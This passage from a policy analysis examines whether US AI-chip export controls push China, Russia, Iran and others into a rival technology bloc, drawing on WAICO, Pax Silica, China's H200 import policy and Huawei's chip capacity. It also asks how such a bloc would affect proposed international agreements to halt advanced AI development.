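The ten countries in the middle rows could still matter to a future bloc. Their governments know that an American official can delay or refuse their next order of chips, so they have a reason to keep a second supplier available. But the controls didn't necessarily drive them into WAICO. Brazil and Indonesia signed four months before the new rule applied to them, and China's money and training are reason enough to join.

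Other political ties probably explain much of the membership. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, an article on the Hungarian university blog Ludovika, points out that Serbia has received a lot of Chinese investment. Hárs also links India's absence partly to the membership of its rival Pakistan, which relies heavily on Chinese weapons. India has the world's largest population and a huge software industry, so a common AI standard without it would lose many potential users.

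### Statements by the SCO and BRICS

India does belong to two older groups that have issued statements on AI. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is a security and economic group of ten states, including China, Russia, Iran and Belarus. Its leaders agreed to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards more closely, according to the text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. They also want the group's association of state banks to help finance AI projects.

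The leaders will coordinate standards only "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", and support for investment projects is voluntary. A state can therefore sign the text without changing a technical rule or funding any data centre.

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and Iran, adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The leaders called for the UN to have the central role and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology, and they defended each country's right to regulate AI in its own way. That right is popular with governments that dislike American pressure, but it makes common rules harder to write.

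Neither BRICS nor the SCO could easily side with the excluded states. India joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain grouping, in February 2026, a month after the United Arab Emirates, another BRICS member. The SCO decides by consensus, so a plan to build an alternative to American chips would need the agreement of India, which is now working with the United States on the same supply chain.

### Russia's alliance network

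Russia has also tried to organise partners of its own. In December 2024 President Putin announced the AI Alliance Network, which brings together national AI associations and development institutions from Russia, Brazil, China, India, South Africa, Serbia, Indonesia and elsewhere. The members planned to do joint research, discuss regulation and help companies sell AI products in one another's countries.

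The members are associations rather than governments, so they can introduce a Russian company to an Indonesian customer but can't change import rules or grant licences. They also come mostly from states that the United States doesn't exclude. This makes sense for Russian AI companies, because Brazil and India are far larger markets than Belarus and Iran.

Russian officials and Sberbank also offer foreign countries help with "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country can run on its own machines and adapt to its own language and laws. Sberbank made this easier in November 2025 by publishing the weights of a large GigaChat model. A foreign ministry wary of both American and Chinese companies might find the offer useful.

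But Russia can't supply the accelerators, so a country that accepted a GigaChat model would have to buy them elsewhere, probably from Nvidia. It could also download a Chinese model instead, as T-Bank and Yandex did. Russia is a small competitor of China in this market, and WAICO gives China a permanent place to meet the customers.

### What a working standard requires

WAICO hasn't adopted any working standards comparable to CUDA or those of the Soviet bloc's Ryad partners. A working standard is one that engineers must follow if they want their products to function, whereas a declared standard is a text that governments or companies have agreed on. CUDA became a working standard without any treaty.

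WAICO could still have some influence through declared standards. CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia, argues that WAICO doesn't need to replace existing bodies. China could use it to make its approach to AI governance seem normal, and members could then promote that approach in more influential bodies. There is some precedent. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were proposing facial recognition standards at the UN's telecommunications agency, and that many developing countries adopt the agency's standards as policy. Joint proposals there by WAICO members would strengthen CEIAS's argument.

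That would affect how governments test or buy AI systems, but it wouldn't end anyone's dependence on CUDA. A training program usually starts with a framework such as PyTorch, which lets engineers describe the model without worrying much about the chip. The framework calls routines that specialists have tuned for one make of chip. A compiler turns the rest of the program into instructions for that chip, and another set of routines moves data between thousands of chips. Members would need a substitute for each of these layers, as well as tools for finding faults.

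Huawei has most of the components needed for a shared AI standard. Engineers can use CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, with PyTorch or with Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. In August 2025 Huawei said it would make CANN open source. That would let foreign engineers inspect the code and fix some problems themselves, which should reduce their dependence on Huawei, although Huawei still designs the chips it runs on.

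Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Russian laboratory wants to run a model that uses 500 tuned routines, and CANN already has good versions of 480. If an engineer needs three weeks to write each of the remaining 20, moving the model to CANN would take 60 weeks of work. The laboratory could publish the new routines, and an Indonesian laboratory with the same model would then not need to write any. WAICO could organise such exchanges fairly cheaply.

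The exchange works only if both laboratories have Ascend chips, because routines tuned for an Ascend don't run on an Nvidia card. A shared software stack therefore has to start with a reliable supply of hardware, which most WAICO members don't have yet.

A member would also have to trust Huawei for many years. If China restricted exports after the member had trained its engineers on Huawei's CANN software, the member would have to retrain them or do without new chips. China's draft export controls would generally allow such sales, but the government could revise them again.

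### Who uses Huawei's software?

So far, most users of Huawei's Ascend chips are Chinese. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, for example, has trained large models on them. When DeepSeek published an experimental model in September 2025, it also released code for running the model on Ascend chips. Programmers abroad could download the code, but few had the chips to run it.

China hasn't settled on one software stack either. Cambricon and Moore Threads have their own programming tools, so a developer who leaves CUDA has to choose among several smaller systems. In July 2025, at the Shanghai conference where Li had just proposed WAICO, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers announced an alliance with Chinese model developers to make their products work together. This alliance is much closer to building a working standard than WAICO, but its members are Chinese companies.

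Huawei has looked for customers abroad, but mostly outside the sanctioned states. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that it had offered small numbers of an older Ascend chip to potential buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a sale. These buyers can pay well, and handling their payments is less risky for a Chinese bank than handling Iran's. Russian firms such as T1 have tested Chinese accelerators, but Nvidia still dominated the Russian market in 2025.

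American policy also discourages foreign buyers. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the necessary licence. A company in Brazil that installs Ascend servers therefore takes a legal risk that it wouldn't take with Nvidia.

Malaysia showed how sensitive such purchases can be. That same month, a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026 for a national AI project. The minister's office withdrew the statement within about a day, after an American official drew attention to it, and Huawei said it hadn't sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. Malaysia hoped to get many more American chips than that, and the Huawei deal could have put them at risk. Russia can't expect to get American chips, so it would be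 freer to adopt Huawei's stack if it could get the hardware.

### Washington asks countries to choose

The American alternative to WAICO is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Kazakhstan, according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026). Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the United States encourages them to run joint projects and coordinate export controls.

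A larger and looser group of 35 signatories endorsed the American AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026, declaring a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States. That commitment is symbolic, and Pax Silica isn't legally binding either. The American and Chinese groups therefore have similar legal commitments, though their purposes differ more. In both, governments mostly promise to cooperate and remain free to deal with others.

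Washington has considered taking that freedom away. On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories they couldn't also belong to China's rival framework. Stanciuc quotes its main message: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." In the draft, American officials called the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment and "not merely a membership subscription", and urged governments to choose deliberately, without naming China.

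The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". So the draft is good evidence of what some American officials wanted in August, but it doesn't show that the government made the demand.

The officials had some practical reasons for concern. Pax Silica members are supposed to plan investments and export controls together, and a member that also works closely with China might pass on what it learns. It might also supply minerals to the American side one year and to China the next. China has used its control of minerals to retaliate in trade disputes, so the United States wants suppliers that will keep selling in a crisis.

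Beijing had set out the opposite position a month earlier. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI shouldn't be a "solo performance" by one country but a "symphony of global collaboration". Chinese officials had also said that WAICO members could keep working with anyone they liked. This is generous, but it also suits China, because most potential members have more to lose by offending the United States than by staying out of WAICO. If China demanded exclusive membership, it would attract far fewer members.

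An American demand that countries choose between Pax Silica and WAICO would be risky for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country values its place in Pax Silica at 6 and its place in WAICO at 2, while another values them at 2 and 3. Each would rather belong to both. If Washington makes them choose, the first leaves WAICO, but the second leaves Pax Silica and becomes more dependent on China. The United States would gain a more reliable group of partners but also make WAICO look more like a bloc.

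### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan is the only country publicly known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It became Pax Silica's first Central Asian member in June 2026. In July, its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. According to Stanciuc, the WAICO signature alarmed Washington and led to the draft letter.

Both sides have reasons to want Kazakhstan. It has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, and it lies between China and Russia. Its customs union with Russia makes it a possible route for restricted goods. American officials might want it inside Pax Silica partly to press it to police that route.

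Kazakhstan can't easily give up its ties to either side. It needs American licences for more Nvidia chips like those in its supercomputer, but China is one of its largest trading partners and most of its oil exports reach the sea through Russia. The Kazakh government has tried for decades to stay on good terms with all three powers, and joining both AI groups within a few weeks fits that policy.

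If Washington insists on a choice, the chip licence is probably its strongest source of pressure. WAICO doesn't yet offer anything as valuable, so Kazakhstan might leave it without losing much. China could respond by offering Ascend servers on good terms, which would be a stronger sign of bloc-building than anything WAICO has done so far.

China still counted 38 WAICO founders in November, so it apparently didn't consider Kazakhstan to have left. But Kazakhstan isn't publicly known to have ratified the agreement. It can leave its signature in place and delay ratification for as long as it wants to avoid choosing.

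## How much of the cooperation was caused by exclusion?

Kazakhstan signed up to China's AI organisation while it could still buy Nvidia's chips, so exclusion can't be the only reason governments sign up. We can't observe how much the excluded states would have cooperated since 2022 without the controls, and the statistical studies of older sanctions cover goods very different from AI accelerators. But we can check whether cooperation grew after each new restriction, what China did when the United States offered it some chips again, and how buyers changed suppliers as they gained or lost access.

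### Did cooperation grow after each restriction?

China and Russia were working together long before the chip controls. *China-Russia cooperation in advanced technologies* (Lee, 2022) dates their "strategic partnership" to 1996. *A new Sino-Russian high-tech partnership* (Bendett and Kania, 2019) mentions a joint science park that opened in Changchun, China, in 2006. The table draws mostly on these two reports.

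| Date | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Western sanctions on Russia over Crimea | Huawei overtook Ericsson and Nokia in the Russian telecoms market |
| May 2015 | "Made in China 2025", a Chinese industrial plan; Xi's visit to Moscow | Agreements on the digital economy, then one on innovation in 2016 |
| May 2019 | Huawei on the US Entity List | Huawei's AI agreement with a Russian state programme in August; joint laboratories at ten Russian universities by 2020 |
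| February 2022 | "No limits" statement, invasion of Ukraine, chip controls on Russia | Huawei reportedly stopped taking Russian orders in March |
| October 2022 | American chip controls on China | China reportedly barred exports of Loongson processors to Russia |

The 2014 sanctions influenced Russian policy. Lee reports that the Kremlin reviewed its relations with China afterwards and decided that the benefits of moving closer outweighed the risks. But the sanctions mainly restricted finance, arms and oil equipment. Russian companies could still buy most computer chips, so the Kremlin was responding to sanctions in general, not to exclusion from AI supply chains.

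Huawei's case is closer to AI. Bendett and Kania thought the American campaign against the company had contributed to "unexpectedly rapid" cooperation with Russia. When Huawei lost Google's version of Android, it took an interest in Aurora, a Russian operating system for phones, and its Russian laboratories helped develop Huawei's own system. Exclusion evidently gave Huawei more use for Russian engineers. But the company had begun opening new research centres in Russia in 2018, a year before the United States put it on the Entity List, and Lee notes that skilled workers and good research institutes attracted Chinese firms to Russia anyway.

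In March 2022, when Russia needed Huawei more than ever, the company reportedly stopped accepting new Russian orders and delivering equipment under old ones. According to Lee, Huawei couldn't risk even stricter American controls. As in the earlier supplier example, the 2019 listing had pushed Huawei towards Russia by reducing what it could lose from dealing with the country. The war then raised the risk that further exclusion would take the rest, which kept the company away.

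A similar effect from the October 2022 controls on China is hard to find. Within two months China had reportedly become less willing to sell processors to Russia. The Tramplin processor and Sberbank's search for accelerators came years later, after a long war and many other sanctions, so their timing alone doesn't show that the chip controls led to them.

### China wanted its own chips before 2022

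Made in China 2025 covered ten industries and aimed for Chinese firms to supply 70 percent of the country's core components and materials by 2025. Mishel Kondi, an analyst at C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that the plan "precedes export controls", which is true of the 2022 controls but not of all American controls on Chinese computing. In February 2015, three months before China published the plan, the United States put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from selling them its best processors. Officials must have already been working on such a large plan, so the listing can't have caused it, but it probably confirmed their fears.

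A government can also respond to exclusion before it happens. Lee cites Xi's view that the greatest danger to China is foreign control of its "core technologies". If Chinese planners were already preparing for an embargo in 2015, fear of exclusion was one of their motives, even though the main controls came seven years later. The dates are therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they first appear.

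The plan also had little effect on which chips Chinese AI companies bought. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (2026). The zero is doubtful, since IDC put Nvidia's share at about 55 percent for 2025, but nobody disputes that Nvidia once dominated the market. Chinese companies kept buying American accelerators for years despite their government's policy of self-sufficiency, and they changed suppliers mainly after the American and Chinese governments restricted sales.

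Made in China 2025 is good evidence that China would have tried to make its own chips even without the 2022 controls. But the plan doesn't directly concern Russia or Iran, so it doesn't show whether China would have shared the chips with them.

### What China did with the offer of H200s

In January 2026 the United States made it easier for China to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders and that it won't ship more than half as many chips to China as to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each shipment.

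The exporter must also list the remote users in Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and several other countries who would have access to the chips. A Chinese cloud company that wanted to rent H200s to a Russian bank would therefore have to reveal this to Washington. If China had accepted the chips on these terms, its companies would have had more to lose by helping other excluded states.

Chinese companies were eager to buy the H200 and had ordered more than two million, almost three times Nvidia's stock, at about $27,000 each, according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Their government was much less keen, and had blocked most sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, since about August 2025. A week before the new American rule, officials reportedly asked some companies to pause their H200 orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells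 tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). On 14 January, the day after the United States announced the rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let the H200 in. Officials had also told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary, and one source described the instructions as "basically a ban for now".

The ban later loosened a little. Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers by May, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them all.

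By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Meanwhile, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier.

Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter ending on 25 October but had no current plans to send more. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, or roughly 4 percent of the original orders. Kress gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had just changed its chief executive, and the US government had issued new chip rules the day before, so Chinese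 reluctance may not have been the only cause.

### What does it mean to refuse the chips?

China may mainly be protecting its own chipmakers. Officials reportedly told companies in July that they could import some H200s to train models but should preferably run those models on Chinese processors. This would give the companies the foreign chips they most needed and leave Huawei with a large market. If so, the Chinese government is now doing more than the US government to limit China's supply of H200s.

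But earlier American decisions probably made protection more attractive. Within about a year the United States banned the H20, allowed it again, and then approved the much better H200. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that this president or the next might reverse the policy again. If officials reasoned this way, China refused the chips partly because of past exclusion, and relaxing the controls wouldn't quickly undo their effect.

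Beijing might also have been bargaining, refusing the H200 in the hope of getting Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Reuters couldn't establish whether the customs order was a permanent ban or a tactic in trade talks. The limited approvals since then fit bargaining and protection about equally well.

The refusal is evidence that China wants to be self-sufficient, but not that it wants a bloc. If Beijing had let in all 600,000 chips, Chinese companies might have needed fewer Ascends, and Huawei might have had more to sell to Sberbank. The two aren't perfect substitutes, since the H200 is especially useful for training and Huawei's 950PR mainly runs finished models. Still, keeping the H200s out worsened the shortage at home, and that shortage is one of the main reasons for Huawei not to export. A government that prioritized equipping its partners would probably have let more H200s in.

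Iran responded differently to an offer of access. After the nuclear deal relaxed sanctions in January 2016, Iran ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus and 80 from Boeing. It also signed a gas contract with the French company Total and a Chinese state company, which was a junior partner. When the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, Total withdrew. The Chinese company took over Total's share but had also left by October 2019. Iran went back to Western suppliers when it could, and it didn't gain a dependable Chinese replacement when it was excluded again.

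### Buyers that gained or lost access

Sberbank and the Emirati AI company G42 moved in opposite directions. Sberbank built its Christofari supercomputers with Nvidia chips in 2019 and 2021, although it was already a partner in Huawei's Russian cloud business and could also have worked with Huawei on AI hardware. It began looking for Chinese chips after losing legal access to Nvidia in 2022. G42 used Chinese hardware until the United States tightened its chip controls on the Gulf in 2023. That December, its chief executive told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out the hardware because it couldn't work with both sides.

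In return, G42 gained American partners and chips. In May 2025 the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where G42 and American companies are developing a 1-gigawatt computing cluster. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a government-backed Saudi company, each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Earlier on the day of the approvals, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

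The UAE has since received better terms than Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 the United States allowed the Emirati government and approved companies to import AI chips without a licence (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis says the change rewarded Emirati commitments to protect American technology (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). Baker McKenzie, another law firm, adds that Washington also cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its role in an American military operation.

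Even so, the United States kept some control. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, the only Emirati companies on the approved list were G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and their approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security extends it. G42 will therefore have to stay on good terms with Washington to keep its supply.

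The Gulf states would probably have favoured American suppliers anyway. They depend on the United States for much of their defence, and Washington offers its best terms to governments it already trusts. Comparing the UAE with Russia would therefore exaggerate the effect of access. The changes within G42 and Sberbank are better evidence, because each company started with one side's hardware and turned to the other's when American policy changed. But Chinese accelerators had also improved by 2026, so Sberbank might have considered them even without sanctions.

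The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no accelerator industry to protect, so they could accept Nvidia's chips without hurting a domestic company like Huawei. Russia and Iran are closer to the Gulf states than to China in this respect. Nvidia cards still make up most of the Russian market, so a renewed offer of legal access would probably attract many Russian buyers.

### War, oil, price and a common rival

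The effects of the war in Ukraine are especially hard to separate from those of exclusion because the war caused the chip controls on Russia and increased Russia's need for Chinese goods. Some cooperation would have grown even if Russia could still buy from Nvidia. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China-Russia Fact Sheet* (2026) describes leaked documents in which China proposed developing swarms of attack drones with Russia. Russia would contribute what it had learned at the front, and China would contribute AI and large-scale manufacturing. The war made Russia a valuable partner for such a project regardless of which chips its companies could buy.

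Oil and gas account for about a third of trade between Russia and China, and China takes half of Russia's crude exports. Western sanctions forced Russia to sell oil cheaply, but those sanctions are separate from its exclusion from AI supply chains. China has been cautious even about oil, and its state companies suspended purchases of seaborne Russian oil in October 2025, when the United States sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies. Oil revenue helps Russia pay for Chinese electronics, but it doesn't explain why Sberbank would choose a Huawei Ascend chip over an Nvidia one.

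Price might explain that choice, if Maggard is right that Russian civilian firms can't afford enough Western chips. But exclusion is one reason Western chips cost so much in Russia, since resellers charge for their risk and trouble. Russian buyers also have less money than Chinese ones. The most popular card in the Russian accelerator market in 2025 was Nvidia's RTX 4060, an inexpensive gaming card. One could estimate how much exclusion adds to the price by comparing what the same card costs in Moscow and in a nearby country without sanctions.

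Both governments also want to limit American power. In July 2025 China's foreign minister reportedly told the EU's top diplomat that China couldn't accept a Russian defeat, because the United States could then concentrate on China. China would have this strong reason to help Russia even without export controls. But it should apply to accelerators as well as machine tools, and China has publicly delivered very few accelerators. Opposition to the United States may explain why the partnership survives, but not why China helps so much more with some technologies than with others.

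Exclusion from the chip market probably matters most for Russian civilian companies that need computing power. For the drone projects, the war seems more important. China decided to build its own chip industry before the main controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy Chinese chips.

### Do the controls create the rival they are meant to stop?

Chip sellers and some analysts argue that exclusion does push sanctioned states into a technology bloc. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The best argument for this view is that Chinese engineers who use Nvidia's chips keep writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and their employers help pay for Nvidia's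 next generation of chips. If they can't use Nvidia's chips, Huawei gets the customers, the money and the code. It can then sell a tested system to Russia, Iran or anyone else that the United States excludes.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a similar argument for the January rule. He said in the bureau's announcement that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia and Kessler both have an interest in this argument. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in one quarter, and Kessler was defending his bureau's policy. He had also pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

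Lee's version of the argument is more directly about cooperation. As in the supplier example, China should become less cautious towards Russia as the West cuts China off. Lee wrote this in 2022 for a research institute at an Australian university and had no commercial interest in selling chips. Huawei's growth in Russia after 2018 supports the argument, but its withdrawal in 2022 shows that even a heavily restricted company can still have enough to lose to be cautious.

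Tom's Hardware goes further, suggesting that Western policy may have helped create the trading bloc it was designed to prevent. Its examples, mainly Sberbank, Tramplin and Element, are better evidence of a customer relationship than of a bloc.

Defenders of the controls reply that China would have built a rival industry regardless. Kondi thinks it is a mistake to treat China's strategy as a response to export controls. She also thinks the controls have created "real challenges" for Chinese computing, and that more access to advanced chips would speed up China's efforts to replace foreign technology. If China intends to drop Nvidia as soon as Huawei's chips are good enough, selling it better chips only helps its AI companies until then. The controls also keep accelerators scarce, so Huawei has few to spare for Russia.

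China's response to the H200 gave the defenders a useful example. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip. If the Chinese government won't let companies buy American chips, the United States can't use those chips to keep China dependent. But Chinese companies did want the chips, and a more reliable offer several years earlier might have had a different result.

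The defenders have interests too. C4ADS investigates illicit trade, and governments have more use for its work when they enforce sanctions. The politicians Chuck Schumer and John Moolenaar, who called for new chip controls in the annual defence bill in November 2026, can gain support by appearing tough on China. The Chinese government wants the United States to lift its controls, so it benefits when foreigners believe the controls backfire. Huawei profits from the import restrictions that protect it from Nvidia.

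Much of the disagreement is about how long the shortage of Chinese chips will last. The supplier example suggests that the controls could delay a bloc while those chips are scarce and make one more likely once Chinese factories catch up. Chip sellers tend to stress the later risk, and defenders of the controls stress the present shortage, so evidence from 2026 can't fully settle the argument.

### What data would separate the causes?

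The most useful data would be a monthly record of Chinese accelerator exports, with the seller, destination, price and date of each contract. Customs categories are too broad to provide this. With such a record, analysts could see whether Huawei charged Russian buyers more than others and whether its exports rose or fell when chips became scarce in China.

Analysts could also compare Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones, since the United States added companies to the list at different times. In a hypothetical example, listed chipmakers increased their Russian sales from 10 to 18 in the two years after their listing, while similar unlisted ones went from 10 to 15. The war, Russian demand and Chinese foreign policy affected both groups, so the unlisted companies' increase of 5 is a rough estimate of how much the listed companies' sales would have risen anyway. The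 listing would then account for only 3 of the listed companies' increase of 8.

This comparison would work only if the listed and unlisted companies were similar. The United States lists some companies because they already sell to Russia. Including them would confuse cause and effect, so analysts would have to choose companies listed for other reasons. Unlisted companies might also stop selling to Russia for fear of being listed, and the comparison would then overstate the effect of a listing. Several dozen companies might be enough for such a test, but Loongson alone is not.

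Other records would help explain the decisions behind the sales. Bank refusals would show how often willing sellers lost Russian orders because no bank would handle the payment. Applications under China's draft export controls would show whether Beijing treats Russian buyers better than others. If Chinese agencies release their discussions of the H200, historians may learn whether officials wanted to protect Huawei, gain something in the trade talks, or avoid another sudden American ban.

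Nvidia's halt in November 2026 could be a better test than the 2022 controls, which came in the same year as the invasion. If the halt lasts, Chinese companies will have lost a legal source of chips without a new war starting at the same time. If Lee is right, Chinese suppliers should gradually become more willing to deal with Russia. If scarcity matters more, they should send even fewer accelerators abroad, at least until Chinese factories can produce enough for ByteDance.

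## Would such a bloc be harder to bring into a halt on advanced AI?

The difficulty of bringing such a bloc into a halt depends mainly on whether China joins. China could keep supplying Russia, Iran and Belarus if it stayed out, but it would be helping to enforce the cut-off if it joined.

### What the proposals ask of outsiders

Two proposals set out terms for states that don't join. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop AI development above fixed limits. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) instead proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would let frontier development continue in states whose AI rules met the standards of a new international agency. Both proposals use access to chips as an incentive in much the same way.

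| | Draft halt agreement | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| States that must join | The United States and China | The main producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea |
| What outsiders lose | AI chips, chipmaking tools and, unless members authorise the sale, other chips of 28 nanometres or finer | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them |
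| What members get | Monitored use of AI chips, and possibly security benefits and shared infrastructure | Chips for frontier training |
| Further penalties | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action as a last resort | Mainly the loss of chips |
| How an outsider gets in | By signing and accepting inspection | By meeting the agency's standards, after which members reassess |

Belfield expected China to stay outside at first. Scher and colleagues make China one of two founding members of an Executive Council that takes its main decisions by consensus.

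If the United States and its allies started a halt without China but kept the draft's rule on ordinary chips, China would also lose the ordinary chips it can still buy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But Western chipmakers would lose a huge market, and China could retaliate by withholding gallium and other minerals.

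The draft would give China easier access to Nvidia's products, since members could normally sell each other AI chips. But sales of chipmaking tools would need the Executive Council's consent, which gives the United States a veto. Scher and colleagues want this stricter rule because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Members would also have to stop research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. That would hold Huawei roughly where it is, several years behind Nvidia. In return, as Scher and colleagues admit, the United States would give up its lead in AI. China's reluctance to import the H200 suggests that it may put little value on the offer of more American chips. It may also strongly dislike a ban on improving its own.

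The coalition can't threaten Russia and Iran with the loss of chips that it no longer sells them, so it would have to offer to restore the supply. But the controls on Russia are mainly a response to the war in Ukraine, and those on Iran have several causes, including its nuclear programme. Russia could accept every limit on AI and still be under sanctions. The coalition would have little to offer unless it was willing to separate AI chips from those disputes.

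### How a hub changes the threat

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state uses 100 units of new computing a year. It makes 10 itself and gets 90 from the coalition.

| Situation | Made at home | From the coalition | From China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any cut-off | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| After a cut-off, with no other supplier | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After a cut-off, with China replacing 60 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
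| After China joins the halt and stops supplying | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The state would lose 90 units by staying outside the halt if nobody helped it, but only 30 if China did. Suppose its government would accept a loss of up to 50 units to keep its freedom to develop AI. It would refuse to join while China was outside the halt and helping it, but agree once China had joined and the help had ended.

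The same numbers apply when the coalition offers access to a state it has already excluded. If the state has 10 units and joining would raise that to 100, it would gain 90. If China already supplies another 60, it would gain only 30. Chinese supply therefore weakens the coalition's offer of access as much as its threat to cut access off.

China's signature might not stop every sale. Chinese universities kept working with North Korean scientists despite a UN ban that China had voted for, and Chinese traders could likewise keep selling chips. If 20 units still got through, the state would have 30 instead of 10. It would then lose 70 by staying out, which would still be enough to make this government join.

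The pressure would last only as long as China stayed in. The draft lets a member leave after 12 months' notice, but only once it has removed or disabled its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. China seems unlikely to do that to its own industry. If it left anyway and started selling again, its customer would be back at 70 units. The more the excluded states rely on China as their one hub, the more the halt depends on China staying in.

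### How much computing do these states have?

According to Epoch AI, about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put the shares at 75 percent and 15 percent in March 2025. That paper counted large supercomputers and covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so Epoch AI's lower 2026 figure for China doesn't show a decline. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because so little information about them is public.

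The world's total had reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and ten percent of that is 1.7 million. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is roughly a third of the country's computing, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. The two results are close, although they may rest on some of the same data.

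There is no comparable estimate for Russia, but its spending allows a rough one. Russian buyers spent about $750 million on accelerators in 2025. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000, or about $31,000 each. At that price, Russia's spending would buy about 24,000 H100s, 0.14 percent of the world's stock. The true number could be lower because Russia pays more than the normal price, but it also buys cheap gaming cards, which can provide more computing for the money. Iran, Belarus and North Korea presumably have less.

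None of these four states makes accelerators in quantity, so their domestic production is closer to 0 than to the 10 units in the example. Even the 65-nanometre chips Russia hopes to make by 2030 are too old to count as "advanced" under the draft. China is in a much better position because its own chipmakers already supply a large part of its market.

China may have little computing power to spare for such a bloc. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates 4 percent for 2026, even when generously assuming that Huawei makes two million chips. Huawei's weakness supports the paper's argument for keeping the export controls, but its estimate agrees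 with Epoch AI's.

China therefore couldn't replace the coalition as a supplier to a large AI industry, but Russia's is small. A Huawei 950-family chip has about half the performance of an H100, so the company's 2026 target of 750,000 chips is equivalent to about 375,000 H100s. To replace two-thirds of Russia's purchases, as in the example, Huawei would need to send about 32,000 of these chips, or 4 percent of its target. China could do this, though it hasn't publicly done so.

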